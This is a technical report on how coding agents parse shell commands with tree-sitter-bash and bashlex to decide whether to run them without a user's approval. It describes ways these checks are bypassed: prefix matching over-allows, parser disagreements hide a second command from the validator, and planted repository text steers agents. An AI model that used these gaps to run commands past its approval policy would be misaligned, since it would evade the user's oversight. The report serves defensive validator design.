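# Validating AI agents' shell commands with syntax trees: tree-sitter-bash and bashlex

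## What is a syntax-tree validator, and why do coding agents use one?

A syntax-tree validator is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a shell command and decides whether the command may run without a person's approval. Its main users are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model works on a software project by editing files and running programs. The model runs most of these programs through a shell, such as bash or zsh, which interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. Through the shell, an agent can search a codebase, run tests and commit changes, but it can also delete files or send data to another machine.

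Developers who have to confirm every command, even each `ls`, soon confirm without reading, a problem that lecture slides from UT Austin call prompt fatigue. So most products let some commands through automatically and use a validator to separate them from the commands that need a decision. To do that, the validator must identify which programs a command would start. It gets most of that information from the syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the command's text.

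### From proposal to execution

The model outputs a request containing the command as one string, such as `git status && npm test`, and the product around the model decides whether to run it. The validator parses the string, compares the parsed command with a policy (rules from the vendor, the user or an administrator) and returns one of three results. *Allow* runs the command without a prompt, *ask* lets the user decide, and *deny* blocks it. Escalation means passing a command to the user for a decision, or blocking it if no user is present.

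When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the user can allow it once, refuse, or allow it and stop being asked about commands of the form `npm test *`. The last option saves an allow rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex has the same three outcomes, named `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, and applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules* page. The product applies these rules regardless of the model's instructions, which may change what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

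*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, expresses the decision about a command string *s* as rules(parse(*s*)), which returns allow, ask or deny. If the result is allow, the agent passes *s* to a system shell, not the parsed structure that the rules checked. All eight agents (Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex) work this way, so two separate programs interpret the same text. If their interpretations differ, which is called a parser disagreement, the shell runs a different command from the one allowed under the user's policy.

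Mistakes here matter because strangers can steer the model towards a particular command by writing text in the repository files, build logs and issue reports that the agent reads. Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 concern ten mainstream coding agents.

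### What the shell does with the string

The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, describes a shell's work in seven steps. The table follows them for this command, which searches a file of recipes, saves the matching lines and then makes a directory:

`grep -n "salt && pepper" "$HOME/recipes.txt" > hits.txt && mkdir reports`

| Step | Result for the example |
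|---|---|
| Read the input | One line of text |
| Split it into tokens | The words `grep`, `-n`, `"salt && pepper"`, `"$HOME/recipes.txt"`, `hits.txt`, `mkdir` and `reports`; the operators `>` and `&&` |
| Parse the tokens | Two simple commands with `&&` between them |
| Expand the words | `$HOME` becomes, say, `/home/ana`, and the quotation marks disappear |
| Redirect | The shell opens `hits.txt` to receive the output of `grep`, and drops `>` and `hits.txt` from the argument list |
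| Execute | `grep` starts with four strings: `grep`, `-n`, `salt && pepper`, `/home/ana/recipes.txt` |
| Wait | The shell collects the exit status of `grep`, and runs `mkdir reports` if it signals success |

A simple command is one program name with its arguments and any assignments and redirections attached to it. *3.2.2 Simple Commands*, in the GNU Project's bash manual, defines it as a sequence of words that ends at a control operator. The common operators between simple commands are `&&` (run the next one only if the last succeeded), `||` (only if it failed), `;` (in either case) and `|` (feed the output of one into the next). When a program starts, it receives a list of strings called its argv, which begins with the program's own name. It never receives the command line as the user or the model wrote it.

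In an expansion, the shell rewrites words before starting a program, as when it replaces `$HOME` above. One form, command substitution, runs a nested command and inserts its output. For example, `echo "Today is $(date)"` runs both `date` and `echo`. A redirection connects a command's input or output to a file or another stream.

The order of the steps limits what any validator can determine. The shell recognizes quotation marks when it splits the text, so the first `&&` in the example is part of a search phrase and the second is an operator. A parser can reproduce that from the text alone. The shell performs expansion later, while running the command, and the result depends on variables and files that the text does not contain. The standard also has the shell execute each complete command before it splits and parses the next, whereas a validator must check the whole string in advance.

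### Why matching the text goes wrong

Suppose a policy allows `grep` without approval but requires approval for `mkdir`, and the agent proposes `grep -n "salt && pepper" recipes.txt && mkdir reports`. The line should require approval because its second simple command is `mkdir reports`.

The simplest check compares the start of the string with a list of approved beginnings. This string begins with `grep`, so the check allows all of it and `mkdir` runs without a prompt. This error is called an over-allow, because the validator approved a command that the policy was meant to stop. The same would happen with any other program in place of `mkdir`. Anthropic therefore states in its documentation that a rule for `safe-cmd` does not cover `safe-cmd && other-cmd`. The simple check also prompts the user unnecessarily. A rule for `npm test` doesn't match `timeout 30 npm test` or `NODE_ENV=test npm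 test`, although both run the same tests, because neither string begins with `npm test`. Claude Code removes a fixed set of such wrappers and harmless assignments before it compares a command with its rules.

A validator could use a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, to escalate every command that contains `&&`. That catches the example, but it also stops `grep -n "salt && pepper" recipes.txt`, which only runs a search. To avoid this, the pattern has to ignore quoted text. finisky's *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection* points out that code that strips quotations is already a small parser, which can disagree with bash. The shell also removes quoting before it starts a program, so many different strings lead to the same argv, and a pattern has to anticipate all of them. Nesting is a harder limit because command substitutions can contain further command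 substitutions to any depth. Under the POSIX standard, the shell finds the closing bracket by applying the token rules recursively, but regular expressions in the strict sense cannot match brackets of unlimited depth.

A more careful method splits the string at its operators and looks up the command name in each piece. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes one such design for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs coding agents as part of a repository's automation. The parser splits the text at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, but not inside quotation marks or command substitutions. It drops leading assignments from each piece, takes the first word that is not a shell keyword, and removes duplicate names. For example, it extracts `npm`, `git` and `head` from `NODE_ENV=test npm test && git status | head -n 5`. It correctly extracts `grep` and `mkdir` from the recipe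 search.

However, the parser returns only a list of command names, so `git status` and `git log` both become `git`. A rule may contain a full command such as `ls /tmp`, but under the specification that kind of rule works only when the parser finds at most one name. If a user has approved exactly `ls /tmp` and also `pwd`, the harmless command `ls /tmp && pwd` is still blocked. The only fix is to approve `ls` with any arguments, which permits more than the user wanted. GitHub acknowledges these limits in the specification, which states that this is not a full shell parser, requires a denial when the parser finds no name and no exact rule matches, and forbids treating the parser's output as proof that a command is safe.

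Tokenisers only split a command into words and operators, though they handle quotation marks properly and keep the arguments. Several agents have used the JavaScript library shell-quote for this. In OpenAI's own example, it turns `beep || boop > /byte` into a flat list of five items: `beep`, the operator `||`, `boop`, the operator `>`, and `/byte`. Nothing in the list marks `/byte` as a file to write to or ties it to `boop`. The validator needs its own code to rebuild that grouping, as it does for brackets and loops. If that code treats `/byte` as an ordinary argument, it misses a file write. If it refuses to approve any command containing `>` automatically, the user gets a prompt even for harmless redirections.

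### The move to syntax trees

A parser with a grammar for the whole language does the grouping itself. For the recipe example, the tree has this shape:

```
program
└── list
    ├── command   grep -n "salt && pepper" recipes.txt
    ├── &&
    └── command   mkdir reports
```

The validator can now collect every piece labeled `command`, derive an argv from each, and apply the policy to each argv in turn. The quoted `&&` is part of an argument, so the parser doesn't treat it as an operator.

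Codex gained this ability on 24 July 2025. Its older TypeScript version had used shell-quote, and the newer Rust version could until then recognise only single commands as safe. OpenAI's engineers added tree-sitter-bash, a bash grammar for the parsing system tree-sitter. (Bashlex, the other parser this report covers, is a Python library.) They reasoned that if two expressions are each safe, joining them with `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|` is also safe. Before the change, Codex could approve `grep -R "Cargo.toml" -n` but not the same command followed by `|| true`, a common way of ignoring a failed search. After the change, it approved both. It still did not approve `ls || (pwd && echo hi)`, because the change did not cover bracketed groups. The first benefit the engineers described was fewer needless prompts, without looser rules for individual commands.

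Claude Code also moved to a syntax-tree validator. Its earlier validator combined shell-quote with a hand-written character-by-character scanner, and finisky, a blogger who analysed the product's code in April 2026, counted 23 checks based on regular expressions. The newer validator parses with tree-sitter, extracts an argv for each simple command, and fails closed, meaning it asks or refuses when it cannot interpret the text. The old checks were still running alongside it, and the product logged every case where the two results differed. Anthropic's public documentation does not name the parser, but it says that Claude Code judges each part of a compound command separately and prompts when it cannot fully parse one, which fits this design.

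Li's tests give some idea of how much the validation method affects over-allows. One set contains 405 combinations of shell syntax, all of which broke a read-only policy when bash ran them. Roo Code, which builds on shell-quote, allowed 55.8% of them, and Cline, which uses regular expressions and token checks, allowed 44.0%. Five of the six validators that build trees allowed between 1.5% (Mistral Vibe) and 4.0% (Gemini CLI). The sixth, Qwen Code, parses with tree-sitter-bash but still allowed 54.6%. Li found that the order of Qwen Code's rules let a user's allow rule override a warning that the parser had correctly raised, and blames this fault for its poor results on two other sets of attacks. A correct tree therefore doesn't help if later code ignores what it contains. The products differ in their rules as well as their parsers, so parsing doesn't explain the whole gap, but rules alone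 can't easily explain why five tree-based products each allowed less than a tenth as many combinations as Roo Code or Cline.

### A validator is not a sandbox

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program, such as allowing it to write only inside the project directory or blocking its network access. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, from the approval policy, which controls when it must stop and ask. A validator belongs to the approval side. It checks the command's text and has no effect once the program starts. For `npm test`, it can establish that the argv is `npm` followed by `test`, but not which other programs the project's test script will launch, because the command doesn't contain that information. A sandbox restricts those programs too. For this reason, Anthropic warns that a deny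 rule on a shell command is not a security boundary around the program it names.

Li tested 55 commands that use ordinary inspection tools to write files or launch other programs. Given rules that allowed those tools, the Codex validator approved 39 of the commands, though it read their structure correctly. Codex's read-only sandbox, tested without such rules, prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases.

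Products often link the validator to the sandbox, and how they do so affects how much harm a wrong approval can do. When its sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, since the operating system already confines them. In Codex, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox, so a wrongly allowed command gets neither a prompt nor confinement. The validator spares the user a prompt when the policy covers every simple command in the text and escalates all other cases, while the sandbox contains programs that are already running.

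## How do tree-sitter-bash and bashlex turn a command into a tree?

Tree-sitter-bash and bashlex both build a syntax tree from the text of a command without running it. Tree-sitter was designed for code editors, which have to display half-typed programs, whereas bashlex is a port of bash's own parser. The two differ most when a command isn't valid. Tree-sitter still returns a tree and marks the parts it couldn't fit to the grammar, while bashlex raises an exception.

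### How tree-sitter reads a command

Tree-sitter's *Introduction* describes two components: a generator that produces parsers and a library that runs them. The author of a grammar writes rules in JavaScript, and the generator turns them into a parser in C. In simplified form, a rule for pipelines looks like this:

```js
pipeline: $ => seq($.command, repeat1(seq('|', $.command)))
```

The rule defines a pipeline as two or more commands separated by `|`. The generator uses such rules to calculate in advance what the parser has to do in each state for each possible next token, and stores the results in tables. The tables are large. Debian's copy of Tree-sitter's bash grammar, version 0.25.1, contains about 1,080 lines of JavaScript and 352,000 lines of C, most of which the generator wrote.

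Given `ls | sort`, the parser works from left to right:

1. It reads `ls` and treats it as the beginning of a command.
2. It looks at the next token, `|`, which cannot belong to that command, so it wraps `ls` in a `command` node.
3. It reads `|` and `sort`, reaches the end of the text and wraps `sort` in a second `command` node.
4. It joins the two commands and the `|` into a `pipeline` node, which it places under the root node, `program`.

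Tree-sitter can't always choose between two rules by looking one token ahead. If the grammar declares this conflict, tree-sitter follows both readings in parallel, a method called GLR parsing. If both fit the text, it keeps the one with higher precedence in the grammar. Either way, the validator gets a single tree, with no record of the other reading.

Tree-sitter splits the text into tokens as it parses, and at each position it tries only the tokens that the grammar permits there. This suits the shell, where the same word can have different roles. The word `for` starts a loop at the beginning of a command, but in `echo for` it is an ordinary argument. Tree-sitter can distinguish the two because the grammar doesn't allow a loop in the middle of an argument list.

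Regular expressions describe most tokens, but some shell tokens depend on earlier text. The clearest case is the here-document, a block of input inside a command:

```
cat << END
salt
pepper
END
```

The writer chooses the closing marker, here `END`, so no fixed pattern can match it. For tokens like this, a grammar's author can write an external scanner, a set of C functions that tree-sitter calls while it splits the text into tokens. Tree-sitter-bash's scanner stores the marker and then reads lines until one is the same as the marker.

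When the grammar permits any of the scanner's tokens at the current position, tree-sitter passes the scanner a list of them and calls it before trying the ordinary token rules, so the hand-written code takes priority. After recognising a token, the scanner saves its state, such as the marker it needs to match, and tree-sitter can restore that state when it tries an alternative parse or reparses an edited file. Anyone reviewing what the parser accepts therefore has to read the scanner's C code as well as the grammar.

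### What the nodes contain

Tree-sitter keeps a node for every token, including punctuation. Pieces that have their own name in the grammar, such as `command`, become named nodes, while those the grammar gives only as literal text, such as `|`, become anonymous nodes. A program can visit all of a node's children, or only the named ones to get a simpler tree.

A validator that skips anonymous nodes can still find every command name, but it can't tell whether a redirection reads or writes a file. For example, `sort < list.txt` reads the file, whereas `sort > list.txt` overwrites it. Tree-sitter-bash represents both redirections as a `file_redirect` node whose only named child is the filename, so only the anonymous `<` or `>` node distinguishes them.

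Many nodes also have fields, which are labels on their children. A `command` node has a `name` field for the program and an `argument` field for each argument, so the validator can tell the program from its arguments without counting positions.

The generator also produces `node-types.json`, which lists every node type in the grammar. Each entry gives the type's possible fields and children, including which are required and which can repeat. The Rust package includes the same list as a constant, `NODE_TYPES`. Developers writing a validator can go through the list to decide which node types their code will handle. They can also compare the lists for two versions of the grammar before upgrading.

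That comparison is worth making because node types change. An early version of tree-sitter-bash used the name `quoted_argument` for what is now a `string`. If a validator compares type names as plain text, its test for the old name stops matching after an upgrade, without any error. Tree-sitter's own pattern language does report an error when a pattern contains an unknown node type. Tree-sitter's guidelines say grammar authors should raise the major version number for incompatible changes to node types. Tree-sitter-bash is still below version 1.0, where these rules are looser and the advice is to treat the middle number as the major one. A move from 0.25 to 0.26 could therefore break a validator.

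### Why tree-sitter always returns a tree

Tree-sitter's stated aims include being fast enough to parse on every keystroke and robust enough to give useful results despite syntax errors. Editors need that robustness because they have to colour code, indent it and match brackets while someone is typing, when the program is usually incomplete. After an edit, tree-sitter reuses the unchanged parts of the old tree. A validator doesn't benefit from this reuse, because each command arrives whole, but its parser still tolerates syntax errors.

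When text doesn't fit the grammar, tree-sitter can continue parsing in two ways. It can wrap text it doesn't recognise in an `ERROR` node and carry on after it. Or it can insert a token that the grammar requires but the text lacks, which appears in the tree as a missing node with a position but no width. Tree-sitter assigns a penalty to each repair and keeps the tree with the lowest total.

Missing nodes are easy to overlook. In a 2018 discussion reposted by Lightrun, tree-sitter's creator, Max Brunsfeld, looked into why bash-language-server, which adds bash support to editors, had not reported a syntax error. The script contained an `if` block without its closing `fi`. Tree-sitter had supplied the `fi`, so the tree held an ordinary-looking `if_statement` whose last child had zero length. Brunsfeld guessed that the language server was not checking for missing nodes.

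The inserted `fi` is a good guess at what someone using an editor will type, but it is a hazard in a validator because the tree describes the repaired text while the shell receives the original. If the original is invalid, bash will reject the faulty part, although it may already have run complete lines above it. Valid bash that the grammar doesn't cover is more dangerous, because the shell runs all of it and the validator has only tree-sitter's guess at its structure.

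So a validator must check for both error nodes and missing nodes before it relies on anything else in the tree. It should do this by testing `has_error` on the root. *Node metadata*, part of the documentation for tree-sitter's R binding, defines `has_error` as true if the node is an error node or if any node below it is an error node or a missing node. Searching only for `ERROR` nodes would overlook missing nodes, and checking only the root's type could overlook an error deep inside an argument.

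The sample program in Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash*, the documentation for the Rust package, unwraps the result of `parse`, which stops the program if there is no tree, and then asserts that the root has no error. Unwrapping the result doesn't check the command's syntax. In Rust, `parse` returns no tree only if the program hasn't set a language or something interrupts the parse, so getting a tree back doesn't mean the command is valid.

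A tree can be wrong even when `has_error` reports no error. wrefactor's bug report on version 0.25.1, *Single-bracket test commands are merged across redirected statements*, shows a tree that merges lines bash runs separately into one statement, without any error node. `has_error` catches text that the grammar rejects, but not text that it accepts and parses incorrectly.

### Bashlex, a translation of bash's own parser

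Bash's developers wrote its grammar in a file called `parse.y`, for Yacc, an older parser generator. PyPI's *bashlex* page describes the package as a port of that parser, mostly carried over from the C code line by line. It lists three major differences from the original:

- Bashlex does not execute anything.
- It is reentrant, which means that a program can start a second parse while the first is still in progress.
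- It generates a complete syntax tree.

When bash parses a command such as `echo "Today is $(date)"`, it keeps the substitution as text within a word and processes it later, during expansion. Bashlex has no later stage, so it calls its parser again on the text inside the parentheses and attaches the resulting nodes to the word. A program that uses bashlex can limit how deep this recursion goes, but a validator shouldn't set a limit, because commands below it would be missing from the tree.

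When bashlex can't parse a text, it raises a Python exception. A syntax error produces a `ParsingError` that includes the position of the problem. Some constructs that belong to bash's grammar, but for which bashlex has no code, produce Python's general `NotImplementedError` instead. The calling program has to catch both, and it can then escalate the command. If the developer forgets, the validator crashes without returning "allow", which is inconvenient but safer than continuing with a repaired tree. (It is safer only if the product treats a crashed validator as a reason not to run the command.)

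As a port, bashlex has the advantage of starting from the rules that bash itself follows, whereas the developers of tree-sitter-bash had to write a new grammar. But a port keeps matching the original only if someone updates it. The *bashlex* page on piwheels, which tracks Python packages, lists 16 releases, from version 0.1 in September 2014 to 0.18 on 18 January 2023. Version 0.18 was still the latest on PyPI in November 2026. The copyright notice in the Free Software Foundation's *parse.y* runs to 2025, so bash's maintainers have edited the grammar since the last bashlex release.

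Python developers have newer options. Parable is a bash parser written in Python, and Rable reimplements it in Rust and can also be called from Python. Rable's developers describe it as a complete parser compatible with bash 5.3 and release it under the MIT licence, which allows use in closed-source products.

Bashlex has a more restrictive licence than tree-sitter-bash. Because bashlex is a translation of bash's code, it is under the same licence as bash, version 3 or later of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use it, but a company that distributes a program with bashlex built in must release that program on the same terms. Tree-sitter-bash's MIT licence doesn't require this.

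### The same command in both parsers

This command searches a file of recipes for the text stored in the variable `ITEM` and sorts the matching lines:

`grep "$ITEM" < recipes.txt | sort`

Tree-sitter-bash produces the following tree. Labels with a colon are fields, and the text on the right is the part of the command that a node covers.

```
program
└── pipeline
    ├── redirected_statement
    │   ├── body: command
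    │   │   ├── name: command_name
    │   │   │   └── word                   grep
    │   │   └── argument: string           "$ITEM"
    │   │       ├── "
    │   │       ├── simple_expansion       $ITEM
    │   │       │   ├── $
    │   │       │   └── variable_name      ITEM
    │   │       └── "
    │   └── redirect: file_redirect
    │       ├── <
    │       └── destination: word          recipes.txt
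    ├── |
    └── command
        └── name: command_name
            └── word                       sort
```

Bashlex produces a smaller one. Here the text on the right is the value that bashlex stores in the node.

```
pipeline
├── command
│   ├── word                   grep
│   ├── word                   $ITEM
│   │   └── parameter          ITEM
│   └── redirect               <
│       └── output: word       recipes.txt
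├── pipe                       |
└── command
    └── word                   sort
```

The most important difference is the position of the redirection. Bashlex puts it inside the `command` node, next to the arguments. Tree-sitter-bash wraps the command in a `redirected_statement` and puts the redirection beside it. If a validator built on tree-sitter-bash collects every `command` node and looks at nothing else, it never encounters the redirection. One built on bashlex does encounter it, but has to leave it out when it assembles the argv. (Bashlex labels the filename `output` even though `<` supplies input, so the direction has to come from the operator.)

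Tree-sitter-bash preserves quotation marks, while bashlex removes them. With tree-sitter-bash, the validator therefore needs its own code to remove quotes and interpret backslashes before it has the string that `grep` would receive. Bashlex saves this work, but it stores both `"$ITEM"` and a bare `$ITEM` as the word `$ITEM` with a `parameter` node below it. Bash treats the two differently, passing the quoted form to `grep` as one argument and possibly splitting the bare form into several. To find out which form the command used, the validator has to check the original text, using the start and end positions that bashlex keeps for each node.

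In bashlex, the program's name is the first word after any assignments, whereas tree-sitter-bash marks it with the `name` field. Tree-sitter-bash also classifies arguments by their appearance. In `head -n 5`, `-n` is a `word` and `5` is a `number`, so code that collects only `word` and `string` nodes would miss the last argument. Bashlex parses both arguments as words.

| Shell syntax | tree-sitter-bash | bashlex |
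|---|---|---|
| Text in single quotes | `raw_string` | `word` |
| `$(date)` | `command_substitution` | `commandsubstitution` |
| An assignment such as `NODE_ENV=test` | `variable_assignment` | `assignment` |
| Two commands with `&&` between them | `list` | `list`, with an `operator` node |
| Two commands with `;` between them | Two children of the surrounding node | `list`, with an `operator` node |
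| A loop or condition | `for_statement`, `while_statement`, `if_statement` | `compound`, containing `for`, `while`, `until` or `if` |
| A function definition | `function_definition` | `function` |

Bashlex's other node kinds include `processsubstitution`, `heredoc`, `tilde` (for a `~` that stands for a home directory) and `reservedword` (for words such as `then` and `done`). Its `parse` function returns a list of trees, because commands on separate lines can become separate trees. A validator that examines only the first tree would miss the later lines. Tree-sitter-bash always puts everything under one `program` node.

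### Which products use which parser

Tree-sitter parsers are written in C, so agents written in other languages use them through a binding, which is code that makes a library available in another language. OpenAI's Codex imports the grammar from the Rust package. Agents in JavaScript or TypeScript can load a version compiled to WebAssembly, a portable binary format, as Gemini CLI does. *tree-sitter-bash* provides ready-built Python packages for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Mistral Vibe uses the Python binding.

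All three run the same generated parser and scanner, so they should produce the same tree when they use the same version of the grammar. They also share the grammar's faults. Li found the same tree-sitter-bash defect in the Python package in Mistral Vibe and the WebAssembly build in Gemini CLI.

The WebAssembly version can also fail to load, because the product loads the parser at runtime. In LLxprt Code, a coding agent from Vybestack (2025), the parsing module reports whether a command contained syntax errors. If tree-sitter doesn't load, the module falls back on regular expressions, the weaker kind of check that the syntax tree was supposed to replace.

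Microsoft's editor VS Code has an agent that can run terminal commands, and the editor can approve some of them automatically. In an issue asking for clearer documentation of this feature, Tyriar wrote that VS Code would parse commands with tree-sitter from version 1.106. It would also use the bash grammar for zsh, because it had no zsh grammar, and would therefore miss commands inside constructs that only zsh has. According to Kilo Code's *Terminal Shell Integration* page, Kilo Code uses the tree to help decide which commands to approve automatically, and also to work out which files a command refers to and flag those outside the project.

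The table lists the parser each product uses for its approval check, except in the last row. Li examined the versions current in November 2026.

| Product | Version | What parses the command | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.171.0 | tree-sitter-bash (Rust) | Li |
| Gemini CLI | 0.70.0 | tree-sitter-bash (WebAssembly) | Li |
| Mistral Vibe | 3.1.4 | tree-sitter-bash 0.25.1 (Python) | Li |
| OpenCode | Development code, 12 November 2026 | tree-sitter-bash | Li |
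| Qwen Code | 0.28.3 | tree-sitter-bash | Li |
| Claude Code | April 2026 | tree-sitter, alongside older checks | finisky |
| VS Code | 1.106 onwards | tree-sitter with the bash grammar | Tyriar |
| LLxprt Code | Not given | tree-sitter with the bash grammar (WebAssembly) | Vybestack |
| Kilo Code | Not given | tree-sitter | Kilo Code |
| Continue | Development code, 12 November 2026 | Its own parser, which builds a tree | Li |
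| Roo Code | 3.54.0 | shell-quote, with extra rewriting steps | Li |
| Cline | Development code, 12 November 2026 | Regular expressions and token checks | Li |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Specification 1.1.0 | Its own splitter, which builds no tree | GitHub |
| SWE-agent, through SWE-ReX | SWE-ReX 1.4.0 | bashlex, with no sign of use for approval | Lieret and colleagues |

SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, runs its commands through a separate package called *SWE-ReX*, which requires the bashlex library (Lieret, Jimenez and Yang, 2025). SWE-ReX runs commands in sandboxed shells, detects when each one has finished, and returns its output and exit code to the agent. Its description does not mention deciding whether a command may run.

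OpenHands, another open-source agent, has a function, `split_bash_commands`, that splits text into separate commands, which is a different task from approving them. Qodo's *Validating Bash Command Parsing Implementation in OpenHands* describes the function's tests, which cover here-documents, quoting, comments, commands continued over several lines and invalid syntax. The description doesn't name a parser, so it is unclear whether OpenHands uses bashlex.

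None of the products in the table is known to use bashlex to approve commands. Its licence and lack of releases since 2023 probably discourage its use, as does the fact that it is written in Python, while most of these agents are written in TypeScript or Rust.

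## How does a validator approve each simple command separately?

Once it has a syntax tree, a validator checks each simple command against the policy and applies the strictest result to the whole input. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all do this. They differ in which parts of the tree they search and in how they handle programs such as `timeout`, whose arguments contain another command.

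### The algorithm

In pseudocode, a cautious version looks like this:

```
function judge(text, rules):
    tree = parse(text)
    if there is no tree, or tree.root.has_error:
        return ASK

    commands = []
    for each node in tree:
        if node.type is not in HANDLED_TYPES:
            return ASK
        if node.type is "command":
            argv = build_argv(node)
            if argv is unknown:
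                return ASK
            add argv to commands

    if commands is empty:
        return ASK

    verdicts = [test(argv, rules) for each argv in commands]
    if verdicts contains DENY:  return DENY
    if verdicts contains ASK:   return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

`HANDLED_TYPES` lists the node types for which the developers have written code. `build_argv` turns a `command` node into an argv. It returns no argv if the text alone doesn't determine one, as when an argument contains a variable. `test` compares one argv with the rules and returns ask if none of them matches. The check for an empty list matters because a text that contains only a comment has no commands, so no command can fail the test.

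The last four lines are the combination rule. Let *c*₁ … *c*ₙ be the commands in the list and *v*(*c*ᵢ) the verdict on each. The verdict *V* on the whole text is then:

- allow, if *n* ≥ 1 and *v*(*c*ᵢ) = allow for every *i*
- deny, if *v*(*c*ᵢ) = deny for at least one *i*
- ask, in all other cases

If verdicts are ordered allow < ask < deny, the whole line's verdict *V* is the maximum of the individual verdicts. The order of the commands has no effect, and adding a command cannot make the verdict more lenient. PraisonAI, an agent framework, documents the same rule with the example `ls && cat foo`. If the verdict is allow for `ls` and ask for `cat`, the whole line needs approval.

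Commands that match no rule can break this scheme. runok, a permission checker that Claude Code can call before it runs a shell command, ranks its results deny > ask > allow > default, where default means that no rule matched. Suppose the policy allows only `git status`, and the agent proposes `git status && unknown-cmd`. Allow outranks default, so taking the highest-ranked result would approve the whole line. runok's *Compound Commands* explains that runok prevents this by replacing default with the user's chosen action for unmatched commands before it combines the results. If the user hasn't chosen one, the action is ask.

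When several rules match the same command, Codex applies the strictest one, while Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest priority number. Suppose one rule requires a prompt for all `git` commands at priority 100 and another allows `git status` at priority 200. Under Google's *Policy engine*, `git status` runs without a prompt, but equivalent rules in Codex would produce one. runok also applies the strictest rule. According to runok's *Design Decisions*, this means the order of the rules doesn't matter, but a user can't make an exception to a deny rule without rewriting it. Gemini CLI still checks each command in a chain separately and blocks the whole chain if any part is disallowed, according to *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*.

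### When an approval is sound

The combination rule protects the user only if the validator has the right list of commands. Write *G*(*s*) for the list that the validator extracts from the text *s*, and *B*(*s*) for the list that bash extracts. Li defines the second list as the simple commands into which bash's grammar divides the text, each a sequence of words before expansion. The method rests on this condition:

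*G*(*s*) = *B*(*s*)

When the condition holds, *G*(*s*) and *B*(*s*) are the same list. An allow verdict means that the policy allows every command in *G*(*s*), so it also allows every command in *B*(*s*). The validator has therefore checked every simple command that bash can start from the text.

When the condition fails, so does the argument. Suppose the policy allows `echo` and denies `mkdir`, and a parser disagreement produces these lists:

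| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| *G*(*s*), from the validator | `echo hello` |
| *B*(*s*), from bash | `echo hello` and `mkdir reports` |

The validator approves the input because every command in its list is allowed, and bash then makes the directory. Stricter rules wouldn't help, because `mkdir` isn't in the list and so is never compared with any rule. Li found a tree-sitter-bash defect with the same outcome in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, where the checker's list held a single `echo` but bash ran a second command after it. Parser disagreements account for seven of the 17 root causes that Li catalogued across eight agents.

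For approvals, *G*(*s*) only has to contain everything in *B*(*s*), not equal it, because an extra command can only make the verdict stricter. Validators often rely on this. In `ls recipes || mkdir recipes`, bash runs `mkdir` only if `ls` fails, but the validator can't predict whether `ls` will fail, so it checks both commands.

The rule also assumes, as OpenAI's engineers did for Codex, that commands that are safe separately are safe together. This usually holds, but Anthropic documents an exception. Claude Code treats both `cd` and commands such as `git status` as read-only, yet it prompts the user when a line changes to a different directory and then runs `git`. Git can run hooks, which are scripts stored with a repository, so the `cd` affects what the `git` command might do. Taking the maximum of two separate verdicts would miss this, so Claude Code needs an extra check for the combination.

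### Codex's word-only parser

Codex has one of the strictest versions of the walk. It typically receives a proposed command as a list of three strings, such as `["bash", "-lc", "ls && pwd"]`, where `-lc` makes bash run the next string as a script. OpenAI's published code first checks that the list contains only bash, zsh or sh, then `-lc` or `-c`, then one script. It parses the script with tree-sitter-bash and stops if the root node's `has_error` is true.

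The code then visits every node in the tree. It accepts eleven named node types:

| Purpose | Node types |
|---|---|
| Grouping commands | `program`, `list`, `pipeline` |
| Commands | `command`, `command_name` |
| Words and quoted text | `word`, `number`, `string`, `string_content`, `raw_string`, `concatenation` |

Among the anonymous nodes, it accepts the four operators, the two kinds of quotation mark, and tokens that consist only of whitespace. Any other node ends the walk without a result. These commands from Codex's own tests all fail to produce a list:

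| Command | What ends the attempt |
|---|---|
| `(ls)` | A `subshell` node |
| `ls > out.txt` | A `redirected_statement` node |
| `echo hi & echo bye` | The `&` token, which runs `echo hi` in the background |
| `echo $(pwd)` | A `command_substitution` node |
| `echo "hi $USER"` | An expansion inside the `string` node |
| `FOO=bar ls` | A `variable_assignment` node |
| `ls &&` | A syntax error |

None of these commands is dangerous, but Codex rejects them because its list of accepted node types leaves out part of their syntax. A subshell, for example, runs the commands inside its parentheses in a copy of the shell, and a validator could check those commands as usual. OpenAI's engineers put off supporting subshells when they introduced the parser, and the code still rejected them in February 2026. A list of accepted types makes such delays safe. If a new version of the grammar adds a node type,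 Codex rejects it until someone decides how to handle it, whereas with a list of forbidden types it would accept the new type by default.

If the walk succeeds, Codex builds an argv from each `command` node. The program's name must be a plain `word`, so Codex rejects a command whose name is in quotation marks. It copies `word` and `number` nodes unchanged. It checks that double-quoted strings contain only literal text, then removes the outer quotes from single- and double-quoted text. For example, `echo 'hi there'` becomes `["echo", "hi there"]`, with the space inside a single argument.

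The shell also joins quoted and unquoted pieces into one word if there is no space between them. Codex has handled this since December 2025, when its developers added the `concatenation` type. It processes each piece separately and joins the results, so `echo "/usr"'/'"local"/bin` becomes `["echo", "/usr/local/bin"]`. This helps with ordinary searches such as `rg -n "foo" -g"*.py"`, where `rg` (a fast search tool) receives the argument `-g*.py`. If any piece contains an expansion, Codex rejects the whole script.

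Inside double quotes, bash removes a backslash that comes before certain characters, but this code removes only the outer quotation marks and leaves the backslash in the argument. The soundness condition covers words as well as commands, so a validator whose rules examine whole arguments should either decode these backslashes or escalate strings that contain them.

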